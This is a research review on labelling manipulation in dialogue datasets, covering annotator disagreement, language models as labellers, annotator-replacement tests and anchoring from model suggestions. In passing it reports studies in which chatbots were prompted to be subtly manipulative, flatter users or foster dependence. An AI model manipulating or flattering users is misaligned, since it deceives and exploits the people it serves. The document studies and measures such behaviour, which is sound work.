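Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators as an obstacle to finding the right answer, and there is evidence for removing disputed examples if one takes that view. Leonardelli and colleagues cite work by Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych in which removing low-agreement examples improved classifiers on four of five tasks. They also cite a study by Beata Beigman Klebanov and Eyal Beigman in which hard cases in the training data made a classifier worse at easy ones.

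These results show that filtering can help a model predict majority labels, but not that the minority was wrong. The researchers would see the same improvement if disputed items were simply hard to learn from. Treating disagreement as noise is easier to justify when a project has a detailed codebook. If the rule is that an unanswered question counts as evasion unless the speaker openly declines and gives a reason, an annotator who overlooks that exception has made a mistake.

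### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that annotators also differ because some items have several plausible answers, and that the usual practice wrongly assumes a single ground truth. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had reached a similar view in 2013. According to Davani and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty studied how disagreement related to features of the text and found that it reflected ambiguity in the examples. On this view, a split vote on Ruth's remark can be a sign that the remark itself is ambiguous.

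Disagreement may also reflect differences between groups of annotators. Davani and colleagues cite interviews with people who labeled tweets about gangs. Annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and chose different labels from graduate students. A majority vote would have overruled them wherever students outnumbered them. Similarly, someone who has lived with a controlling partner might recognize a threat that other readers miss.

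*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes further and says that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. That doesn't describe MentalManip, where 14 of the 17 annotators were women and 11 were Asian. Men would outnumber women in only about 6% of randomly chosen groups of three annotators (our calculation). A majority vote favours the largest group on the team. Here that probably made little difference, since men and women agreed with each other 83% of the time, about as often as women agreed among themselves.

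Majority voting can also make labels inconsistent, even when each annotator is consistent. Davani and colleagues point out that if different people judge two texts containing the same phrase, one text may be labelled hateful and the other not. The same can happen in MentalManip, where different groups of three annotators label different dialogues. Suppose 10 of the 17 annotators always consider a certain kind of remark manipulative and the other seven never do. A random group of three will label the remark manipulative 64% of the time and not manipulative 36% of the time (our calculation). A detector's training data would then contain contradictory labels.

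Their remedy is to train one model to predict each annotator's answers separately and combine the predictions only at the end. On 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech by 18 people, this model predicted the majority label with an F1 of 0.595, against 0.573 for a model trained on majority labels. Training took only about two minutes longer. However, the new model did better on only two of six emotion-labelling tasks, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped. After the researchers removed annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four.

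The clearer benefit was in showing when to doubt a prediction. The spread of the predicted answers followed the annotators' disagreement more closely than standard confidence measures did, except on one emotion task. On the hate speech posts, the spread averaged 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, out of a maximum of 0.25. A manipulation detector could use the spread to refer doubtful dialogues to a person.

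The method needs many labels from each annotator, so it wouldn't suit a small dataset like MultiManip. MentalManip is a better candidate. Its annotators labelled about 765 dialogues each and said yes to roughly two-thirds of them, or about 500. By contrast, the emotions were so rare that 1,000 labels typically included only 16 to 40 positive ones (our calculations). *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree, as a middle option between one model for everybody and one for each person.

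### Telling the two apart

Both views can be right about different dialogues in the same dataset. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) therefore does not classify disagreement in advance as signal or noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstood instruction or a software fault. It cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between AI responses, where annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. That proportion could be quite different for manipulation, where annotators must apply unfamiliar technique labels to long texts.

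*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a more testable distinction. In its statistical model, annotators can disagree because they have different ideas of the correct label for an item or because they express their own ideas inconsistently. A team can tell these causes apart by asking the same people to label the item again. If three annotators call Ruth's remark manipulative, two do not, and all five give the same answers a month later, they hold stable and different views. If two of them change their answers, part of the split came from inconsistency. Szczęsny and colleagues had annotators label 30 texts twice, which provides the data for such a test.

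Even stable disagreement can come from annotators misunderstanding the codebook, so the team should also ask them for their reasons. If the project is prescriptive, in Röttger and colleagues' terms, the team can then settle the dispute by applying the written rule, but in a descriptive project it should keep the conflicting labels.

### What to publish

A team should publish every annotator's original answers alongside the reference labels, so that others can combine the answers by a different rule, calculate a different agreement coefficient or compare strict annotators with lenient ones.

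The team should also state how many dialogues it removed at each stage and why, counting ties separately from broken transcripts. It is even better to publish the removed dialogues, so that others can check whether those dialogues have something in common. For instance, if most of the ties in a courtroom dataset were cross-examinations, removing them would leave few cross-examinations for training a detector.

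Model scores should be reported separately for the dialogues that a filter would keep and those it would remove. Suppose a detector is right on 85% of unanimous dialogues and 60% of disputed ones, and 27% are disputed, as in MentalManip. Its overall accuracy is 78% (our calculation), so a reader who saw only the 85% would overestimate it. The 60% also needs careful interpretation because it measures agreement with a narrow majority. Comparing the detector's stated probability with the soft label may be more informative.

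Publishing individual answers can compromise annotators' privacy. Leonardelli and colleagues left out the codes that identify each crowd worker so that nobody could infer an individual's biases, but training a model like Davani and colleagues' requires such codes. The risk is greater in a team of five students, whose classmates may recognize them from a few demographic details. Such a team could use random codes, keep demographic details in a separate file available on request, and ask for the annotators' consent before labeling starts.

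## How well language models label manipulation

People labelled LegalCon because language models had done the job badly in an early trial. Sheshanarayana and colleagues published no figures from that trial, so the best evidence for their judgment is their later test of models on the finished dataset. Other teams have run similar tests on film scenes and chatbot conversations, and larger models have sometimes done much better.

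### LegalCon's tests of two small models

Sheshanarayana and colleagues randomly set aside 15% of the dialogues for testing and asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B LegalCon's three questions about them. Given only instructions, both models answered the yes-or-no question correctly for 60.9% of the test dialogues. A program that always answered "manipulative" would be correct for 62.4% of the full dataset.

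The published scores include precision, the share of flagged dialogues that the annotators had also labelled manipulative, and recall, the share of manipulative dialogues that the model flagged. We calculated the counts and kappas below from these scores, which are consistent with a test set of 156 dialogues, 95 of them manipulative.

| Method | Manipulative dialogues recognized (of 95) | Harmless dialogues recognized (of 61) | Accuracy | Kappa |
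|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "manipulative" | 95 | 0 | 0.609 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, instructions only | 89 | 6 | 0.609 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions only | 57 | 38 | 0.609 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 77 | 20 | 0.622 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, five examples | 71 | 33 | 0.667 | 0.29 |
| CLAIM | 78 | 36 | 0.731 | 0.42 |

On these 156 dialogues, both models scored exactly the same as the program that labels every dialogue "manipulative". Mistral also gave nearly every dialogue that label, while Llama missed many manipulative dialogues but correctly labeled most of the harmless ones.

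CLAIM, the authors' own system, did best. It uses a version of Mistral trained on LegalCon and divides the work among components that infer each speaker's intent, detect manipulation, identify the techniques used and collect evidence. Its kappa of 0.42 ± 0.15 is below the 0.68 between annotators.

The models were far worse at naming the techniques. With instructions alone, Llama listed exactly the right techniques for 38 dialogues and Mistral for six. They recognized the same numbers of harmless dialogues, so apparently neither model got the full list right for any manipulative dialogue. CLAIM did so for about four (our calculation). An exact match is a harsh standard when the annotators' own agreement (alpha) was 0.41, but models this inaccurate could not have labelled the dataset.

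These results support conclusions about only two small models. Sheshanarayana and colleagues describe the models they tested as state of the art, but much larger ones were available. They may have chosen these two because both could run on their consumer graphics card. The only larger model they mention is ChatGPT-4o, which answered the yes-or-no question correctly in their one published example of an error.

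### Older models on film dialogue

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 2 models on MentalManip in 2024. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. Of the 899 dialogues that all three students had considered harmless, GPT-4 Turbo labeled 312 as manipulative, Llama-2-13B labeled 879 and Llama-2-7B labeled 895.

The researchers also published full counts for a test set of 583 unanimously labelled dialogues. We calculated kappa from these counts, treating the students' label as the second annotator's. We reconstructed the last row from precision and recall.

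| Model | Manipulative dialogues recognized (of 399) | Harmless dialogues recognized (of 184) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no examples | 398 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 272 | 111 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 316 | 106 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on MentalManip | 333 | 115 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Without examples, Llama-2-13B labeled all but nine dialogues manipulative, so its kappa was close to zero despite 70% accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo, also without examples, had lower accuracy but a much higher kappa. Even with examples, it wrongly flagged 78 of the 184 non-manipulative dialogues.

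These kappas can't be fairly compared with the students' own 0.596, because that figure includes disputed dialogues, while the test set contains only dialogues on which the students agreed completely. A fair comparison needs people who weren't on the original panel, and the volunteers who relabelled 100 unanimous dialogues for SpeechMentalManip are the closest available. When they read the text, their majority vote was correct on 62% of the manipulative dialogues and 82% of the harmless ones, an average of 72%. The same average is 64% for GPT-4 Turbo without examples, 68% with them, and 73% for the trained Llama (our calculations).

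The volunteers' average has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so they may have been no better than GPT-4 Turbo at matching three students' labels. They missed more manipulation than GPT-4 Turbo did but raised fewer false alarms.

### Detecting manipulation and naming the tactic

Newer models did well at judging whether the chatbot in a ChatbotManip conversation was manipulative at all. Contro and colleagues gave seven large models each conversation with definitions of the tactics, and asked for a yes or no on every label. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall, and its F1 (a combination of precision and recall) on the general question was 0.91. About two-thirds of the annotations were positive, so always answering yes would have scored roughly 0.80 (our calculation).

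Contro and colleagues also trained a small model on their dataset and found its performance comparable to Gemini's. This is true of the average over all eight labels, but on the general question the small model scored 0.81, hardly better than it would by always answering yes.

ChatbotManip may be easier to label than MentalManip. About a fifth of its annotations concern conversations in which the chatbot was told only to be helpful, and a balanced answer about nuclear power is easy to tell from a sales pitch that questions the user's leadership. MentalManip's harmless dialogues all came from a search for manipulation, so they are harder to tell from the manipulative ones.

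Naming tactics was much harder. Gemini's average score over all labels was 0.62, and it scored 0.51 on reciprocity pressure and 0.46 on emotional blackmail. It found 91% of the conversations labelled with fear enhancement, but only 48% of the conversations it flagged for that tactic had the label.

Language models can appear to assign too many manipulation labels on one dataset and too few on another. In MentalManip's manipulative dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo found 62% of the technique labels, but only 31% of the techniques it named were correct. When it named playing the victim role, it was correct about one time in 18. On ChatbotManip, GPT-4o found 56% of the labels it should have, and 67% of the labels it assigned were correct.

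The two datasets differ both in the models tested and in the rules for combining annotators' answers. MentalManip assigned a technique only if two of three students had marked it, while ChatbotManip often assigned one on the basis of a single rating, which could be neutral. A model that applied the same standard to both datasets could therefore appear to find too much manipulation in MentalManip and too little in ChatbotManip.

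### Checking automatic graders against people

Some teams have a language model score manipulation on a scale and then compare its scores with people's. In *CogManip*, GPT-4o scored conversations on 15 strategies, and pairs of annotators independently scored 1,680 of those conversations. After the researchers rescaled all the scores, the correlation between GPT-4o's totals and the human totals was 0.459. The square of this is 0.21, so the two sets of totals share only about a fifth of their variation.

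The researchers call the result strong evidence that GPT-4o's scores are consistent with people's, citing a p-value with 87 zeros after the decimal point. This p-value only rules out a correlation of zero, which is easy to do with 1,680 conversations. A grader could pass that test and still rank many conversations very differently from people.

GPT-4o was also told to find as many strategies as possible, not to give "0 lightly", and to treat a single extra sympathetic sentence as a possible tactic. If this encouragement to find manipulation made its scores too high across the board, the correlation wouldn't show it, because rescaling removes differences in the average score. GPT-4o could also read the private reasoning of the model it was grading, which has no equivalent in courtroom or film dialogue.

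*CogManip* does not report how well the two people in each pair agreed. If their scores had a correlation of only 0.5, even an ideal grader that always gave the average score of a very large group of such people would have a correlation of about 0.71 with either of them (our calculation). The gap between 0.459 and 1 therefore comes partly from the annotators, but how much is unknown.

*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports very low agreement among its human raters. The researchers had a small language model answer users' questions twice, once normally and once with instructions to be subtly manipulative, and GPT-4.1 compared the two answers. For 130 of the questions, three people recruited online also picked the most and least manipulative of three answers: these two and a version the researchers had altered to be more honest.

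Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 and the human majority chose the same answer as more manipulative for 84.3% of the questions. Both usually chose the answer written under manipulative instructions, so they would have agreed on 77.4% by chance. By our calculation, that gives a kappa of about 0.31.

The people agreed even less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for their rankings was 0.23 on the nine kinds of manipulation that the researchers kept for the main tests, and near zero for their choice of the single most manipulative answer. In 72% of their ratings, people ranked the answers produced by manipulative instructions as more manipulative than the normal ones, but they didn't agree on which questions were the exceptions. Because they barely agreed, a grader can't closely match their individual judgements.

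### A subjective task on which models beat students

The best evidence against LegalCon's conclusion comes from a different kind of labelling. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students who had practised for a semester labelled sentences from TED talks, with two students for each talk. They decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's conduct or assessed a thing. A senior researcher and three language models also labelled 440 of the sentences. The table shows agreement with the researcher, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

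| Compared with the researcher | Evaluative or not | Feelings | Conduct | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

All three models agreed with the researcher more than the students did on each kind of evaluation. The models agreed with the researcher as much as the students did, or slightly more, on whether a sentence was evaluative at all.

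The comparison isn't quite fair, because each student figure covers three people and so includes disagreement between the two students. If each figure is roughly the average of its three pairs, a typical student's agreement with the researcher was about 0.26 for feelings, 0.15 for conduct and 0.28 for things (our calculation), still lower than every model's.

A more serious problem is that Imamovic and colleagues chose the models' instructions by testing three versions against the researcher's labels. They excluded the sentences used in that test from the final comparison, but the chosen instructions may still have suited the researcher's way of labelling, an advantage the students didn't have. The students also worked in a foreign language and had no rounds of discussion about their disagreements. So the models matched one expert's labels better than beginners with little support did.

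That is still relevant to manipulation datasets, many of which rely on students. But the models are still not good annotators, because every figure in the table is far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. Imamovic and colleagues consider neither the human nor the automatic labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

The models were also consistently biased towards labelling judgements of conduct as feelings, and found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that judged someone's conduct. A similar bias would matter in a courtroom dataset, where an annotator must distinguish an emotional appeal from a character attack.

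### No published test of the newest models

We found no test of a 2026 frontier model on MentalManip, LegalCon, ChatbotManip or similar dialogues with human labels. The closest result was *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), which reports accuracies of 71% to 91% for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 at detecting seven kinds of harm. All three models did worst on harm to a person's autonomy (71% to 79%), and the researchers suggest that this kind of manipulation is subtle and depends on context. These models were already old when the results appeared.

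*CogManip* included newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to test how manipulative they were. The grader was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The published scores are therefore weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. Newer models probably handle long exchanges and detailed instructions better, which should remove some errors. They still have no access to facts that the transcript leaves out, or to the meaning of "manipulative" that a group of students had in mind.

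### Why models and annotators disagree

Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to mistake general rudeness, such as swearing, for manipulation. This is a plausible cause of false alarms, but they didn't count how many of the 312 harmless dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo flagged were rude. Mistaking rudeness for manipulation also can't explain missed manipulation, which made up 127 of GPT-4 Turbo's 200 errors on the test set when it was given no examples.

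They also plotted the test dialogues so that texts with similar meanings appeared close together. The dialogues GPT-4 Turbo got wrong were mixed in with those it got right. If hostile language had caused most of the errors, the errors might have clustered, though such a plot is a crude test. A better test would be to rewrite rude but harmless dialogues politely and see whether the model changes its answer.

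Some apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as manipulation. The students had instructions and tutorials, but the prompt for GPT-4 Turbo asked whether a dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation" without defining the term, because Wang and colleagues wanted it to resemble an ordinary user's question. Short definitions don't fully solve the problem, however. The prompt for naming techniques included MentalManip's short definitions, and most of the techniques that GPT-4 Turbo named were still wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't try long, detailed rules like those that made models so consistent in Berlin and Swanda's work on harmful content. GPT-4o had detailed rules for each strategy when it graded conversations for *CogManip*, but its scores still correlated only modestly with people's.

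A language model can label manipulation slightly more accurately if it first summarizes what each speaker intended, then judges the dialogue using those summaries. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) tested this procedure with a version of GPT-4 on a sample of MentalManip's unanimous dialogues. Accuracy rose from 0.677 to 0.726. Missed manipulation fell from 187 dialogues to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110.

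Much of that gain came from GPT-4 labelling more dialogues manipulative in a sample where about 69% of them were. In an evenly divided sample, accuracy would have risen only from 66.8% to 68.9% at the same error rates (our calculation). Ma and colleagues designed the procedure because they thought GPT-4 missed manipulation at almost twice the rate that it raised false alarms. Without the summaries, GPT-4 did have almost twice as many misses as false alarms, but it missed 31% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 36% of the non-manipulative ones (our calculation).

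Examples in a prompt may also affect how often a model answers yes more than they improve its ability to recognize manipulation. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo two manipulative examples and one harmless one, its yes answers rose from 345 to 394. When Ma and colleagues used one manipulative example and two harmless ones, the yes answers barely changed, from 514 to 519 (our calculation). The two studies used different samples, so this comparison is only suggestive.

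Missing context affects both people and models, because they read the same transcript. When a film scene doesn't show who is deceiving whom, both have to guess, and they may guess differently. Ma and colleagues asked two annotators to identify the manipulator in 50 manipulative dialogues, and the two agreed on only 74%. After the annotators had settled their differences, the model's summaries identified the right person in 82%. The model was apparently no worse at this than the annotators were before their discussion, although the first percentage measures agreement and the second measures accuracy.

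Models that grade a single answer also have nothing to compare it with. Eshuijs and colleagues tried to fix this by showing the grader a more honest alternative, which they produced by adjusting the answering model's internal activity. GPT-4.1 then gave a randomly picked answer written under manipulative instructions a higher manipulation score than a randomly picked normal one 91% of the time, up from 85% without the alternative. The figure was 88% when the alternative came from asking for honesty, and 78% when it was a second ordinary answer.

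The comparison lowered the result of a weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, from 81% to 73%. All these results cover only nine kinds of manipulation. The researchers had dropped four others, partly because GPT-4.1 didn't consistently prefer the normal answers, so the percentages make GPT-4.1 look somewhat better than it is.

### How far unreliable labels limit a score

Random annotation mistakes would lower even a perfect model's score, but they can't explain much of GPT-4 Turbo's poor result on MentalManip. If each student annotator were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a label that three students agreed on would be wrong only about once in 700 dialogues (our calculation). But the volunteers for SpeechMentalManip matched only 72 of 100 such labels, so either the students share many mistakes or different groups of readers have different ideas of manipulation. In either case,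 a model that labels dialogues sensibly could score around 70%.

The limit is easier to estimate for ChatbotManip because Contro and colleagues published two agreement coefficients for each label. Together, these determine how often two annotators gave the same answer and how often they said yes. We used those two rates to calculate the F1 that one annotator would get if another annotator's answers were the reference.

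| Label | Gemini 2.5 Pro against the reference labels | One annotator against another |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation in general | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Peer pressure | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Negging | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The estimates are rough. They assume that the coefficients come from yes-or-no answers and that annotators said yes to each tactic less than half the time. They are also based on only 100 conversations, in which tactics may have been more or less common than in the whole dataset. Gaslighting is missing because its two coefficients can't both come from yes-or-no answers.

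Even so, Gemini seems to have matched the labels about as well as one screened annotator would match another, and better on the tactics that people found hardest. This is possible because a model's answers can be closer to the group's typical opinion than any one person's. Contro and colleagues conclude that automatic detection isn't yet good enough for monitoring real chatbots. They may be right, but a screened annotator would apparently have been no better at naming the tactics.

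Gemini's score of 0.46 for emotional blackmail therefore depends at least as much on the labels as on the model. A stronger model might also score about 0.46 on the same conversations, and nobody could tell from that score whether it was better at recognizing emotional blackmail.

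## Testing a language model before it replaces or assists annotators

Sheshanarayana and colleagues rejected language models as annotators for LegalCon without stating how well a model would have to perform to be accepted. A fair standard is that the model does as well as another annotator would on the same dialogues. A model that only makes suggestions needs a different test, because the risk is that it will change annotators' decisions.

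### Comparing the model with a second person

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. The researchers had 32,340 replies to label, so they used the language model Llama 3.3 70B and checked its labels against those of two experts. The first expert labelled 320 of the replies. The second labelled 100 of those 320 without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. One question was whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. For this question, Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between the model and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers infer that the difficulty lies mostly in the question, not in the model.

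The two kappas come from different sets of replies, though, and another published figure suggests that the model did worse than a person. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 replies they both labelled, and the model gave the same answer on only 44.9% of those, or 31. Even if it also matched the first expert on all 31 replies where the experts disagreed, it matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100, compared with 69 for the second expert (our calculation). The model looks much better when Alnasser and colleagues merge the four answers into two (kept or softened, and dropped or replaced). It then gave the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time.

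If annotators rarely agree with each other, a model that matches their level of agreement on the same items is still only weak evidence for using it. Suppose half of all dialogues are manipulative and two annotators each label 80% correctly, with unrelated mistakes. Their kappa is 0.36. A model that is also right 80% of the time has the same kappa with each of them, even if all its mistakes are harmless cross-examinations that it labels manipulative (our calculations). A majority vote among several annotators would correct many of their mistakes, but several runs of the model would mostly repeat the same ones. A study that relied on the model would also greatly overestimate how often lawyers manipulate witnesses.

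Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that people would agree. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 language models flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The ranking of the 26 barely changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged instead (rank correlations of at least 0.96), but all three judges might call something flattery that most people wouldn't. Huang and colleagues also checked their judge against human annotators, which does address this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had also helped select the test questions, so a kind of flattery that it overlooks could be missing from both the questions and the scores.

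### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with a second person into a yes-or-no decision. At least three people and the model label the same random sample. Between 50 and 100 items are enough in most cases. The test then has six steps:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Asha. For each dialogue, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as Asha.
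2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as Asha's, and how often hers is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from Asha's result, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than Asha's reduced one.
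5. Repeat the comparison for every other annotator, and adjust for the number of tests.
6. Accept the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In an invented example, Asha, Ben and Carla answer a yes-or-no question about 100 dialogues. Asha can do better than the model only where all three people agree and the model gives the other answer. The model can do better than Asha only where it gives the same answer as Ben and Carla and she doesn't. If Asha does better in 15 dialogues and the model does better in 10, they tie in the other 75. The model then does at least as well as Asha in 85% of dialogues, and she does at least as well as the model in 90%.

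The allowance for students lowers Asha's 90% to 75%, and the model's 85% is significantly higher than that (p = 0.024). If the results for Ben and Carla are the same, the model passes, even after the adjustment for three tests. With the allowance for crowd workers, p is 0.16 and the model fails (our calculations). A team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the results. It should also check the 15 dialogues where the model's label differed from all three people's, since passing the test doesn't improve those labels.

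The basic test is too lenient for rare techniques. If all three annotators find gaslighting in the same five of 100 dialogues and no others, a program that always answers "no" passes with any of the recommended allowances (our calculation). A similar problem arose with a set of rated summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, passed the test for consistency because it also tended to give the top score. Stronger models gave that score less often and did worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

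### A version for changing groups of annotators

The original test requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its program repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per item with the model's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if the results show, with 95% confidence, that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%.

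Of the 201 pairings tested, drawn from 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 passed. The result depended mainly on the task. On a dataset about persuasion, alpha among the human annotators was 0.31, and replacing one label in three with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered it to 0.06. None of the eleven models tested on that dataset passed. On moral judgements of real-life anecdotes, the same model raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. Neither task is the same as labelling manipulation, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a model that handles one subjective task will handle another.

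Some evidence suggests that the test accepts the right models. On one dataset of pictures whose correct labels were known, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, most questions about manipulation have no known correct answer, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

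They recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. LegalCon's alpha of 0.41 for techniques meets that condition, but ChatbotManip's 0.17 for negging doesn't. A model can also pass overall but fit a minority poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

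### When annotators see the model's suggestions

A model that isn't good enough to replace annotators may still help them by suggesting labels, which is called pre-annotation. PsyDefConv, the dataset of psychological defences, used pre-annotation for all 200 dialogues. A system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the annotators two ranked suggestions for each message, with reasons.

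Na and colleagues timed one new annotator on 126 tasks. The annotator averaged 27.6 seconds per task without suggestions and 21.4 seconds with them, a saving of 22.4%. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026), a report on a competition that used the dataset, gives the saving as 24.0%. We get the same figure if we weight both halves of the experiment equally.

| Half of the experiment | Seconds without suggestions | Seconds with suggestions |
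|---|---|---|
| Began without suggestions | 33.10 | 19.66 |
| Began with suggestions | 22.94 | 22.94 |

The annotator worked as fast in the second half, without suggestions, as in the first half with them. If the two halves were otherwise alike, practice saved as much time as the suggestions did, about 6.7 seconds each (our calculation). We can't tell from one person's times how much time other annotators would save. Na and colleagues also report no comparison of the labels this person chose with and without suggestions, which matters more for the dataset than speed.

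The concern is anchoring, where people's judgements tend to move towards an answer they have already seen. It can raise agreement between two annotators without making either more accurate. Suppose two annotators working alone agree on 75% of dialogues, with yes and no labels equally common, so that kappa is 0.50. They then see the same suggestions, accept them without much thought in the same 30% of dialogues, and still agree on 75% of the rest. Agreement rises to 82.5% and kappa to 0.65, even if every suggestion they accepted was wrong (our calculation).

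In an experiment published in 2025 by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, annotators adopted many such suggestions on subjective tasks. The experiment compared three forms of assistance with unassisted work, using 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. They also changed the mix of labels, and language models scored higher when the researchers tested them against the assisted labels.

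The last result is a reason for caution about PsyDefConv, where suggestions from Gemini 2.5 Pro may have influenced the labels. Gemini had the highest accuracy on those labels of any model tested without extra training (56.4%). DeepSeek-V3.2 came within one percentage point, so there is no clear sign that Gemini benefited, but ruling that out would require testing on labels made without suggestions.

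Neither PsyDefConv nor LegalCon reports such a comparison. PsyDefConv's kappa didn't rise after training, but that doesn't rule out anchoring, because the annotators were already rating the system's suggestions during training. LegalCon doesn't report whether its annotators could still see or remember the models' inferences when agreement was measured.

A team can measure anchoring by hiding the model's suggestions from annotators for a randomly chosen group of dialogues, while still recording them. The team then compares how often people's labels match the suggestions in each group. If they match 85% of visible suggestions and 70% of hidden ones, seeing the suggestions raised the match rate by 15 percentage points. With 200 labels in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about eight points (our calculation). The team should also compare kappa and the share of dialogues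 labelled manipulative between the two groups.

A higher match rate isn't necessarily harmful, since a suggestion may help an annotator notice something they missed. The team can distinguish help from anchoring by having a panel label some dialogues from both groups without seeing the suggestions. If annotators accept suggestions that contradict the panel's labels nearly as readily as those that match, they aren't checking the suggestions. The team can also ask each annotator to record an answer before seeing the suggestion, which saves less time but preserves an independent label.

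### Why a rare label produces mostly false alarms

Tests on a dataset can make a model look far more useful than it would be on ordinary conversation, where manipulation is rarer. For example, on the MentalManip test set that Wang and colleagues used, the older GPT-4 Turbo flagged 68% of the manipulative dialogues and 40% of the harmless ones. The table shows our calculations of what those two rates would produce in other collections.

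| Dialogues that are manipulative | Dialogues flagged | Flagged dialogues that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (the test set) | 59% | 79% |
| 30% | 48% | 42% |
| 5% | 41% | 8% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% |

If 5% of 1,000 dialogues are manipulative, the model flags 34 of the 50 manipulative ones and 377 of the 950 harmless ones. Someone who reads all 411 flagged dialogues finds manipulation in about one in 12.

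The true result might be less bad, because ordinary small talk should cause fewer false alarms than MentalManip's filtered dialogues. But the false-alarm rate would still have to fall a long way. If 5% of dialogues are manipulative and a model catches 68% of them, half of its flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than 3.6% of the other dialogues (our calculation). Newer models may come closer to that rate, but we can't tell from a test set in which two-thirds of the dialogues are manipulative.

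### Correcting an estimate with a random human sample

A researcher who counts GPT-4 Turbo's flags would report that 41% of the collection is manipulative when the true figure is 5%. It is tempting to correct the count with error rates from an earlier test:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the rates in the example, the formula gives back 5%. But on MentalManip's full set of unanimously harmless dialogues, the false-alarm rate was 35%, not the example's 40%, and using 35% raises the estimate to about 19% (our calculation). Because a small difference in error rates can change the estimate this much, it is unsafe to borrow them from another set of dialogues.

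It is better to have people label a random sample of the collection itself. In an invented example, the model flags 41% of 10,000 dialogues. Without seeing the model's answers, people label a random 500 of these dialogues and find 5% manipulative. The model flagged 40% of the same 500, so it overstated the share by 35 percentage points. Subtracting 35 from 41 gives a corrected estimate of 6% for the whole collection.

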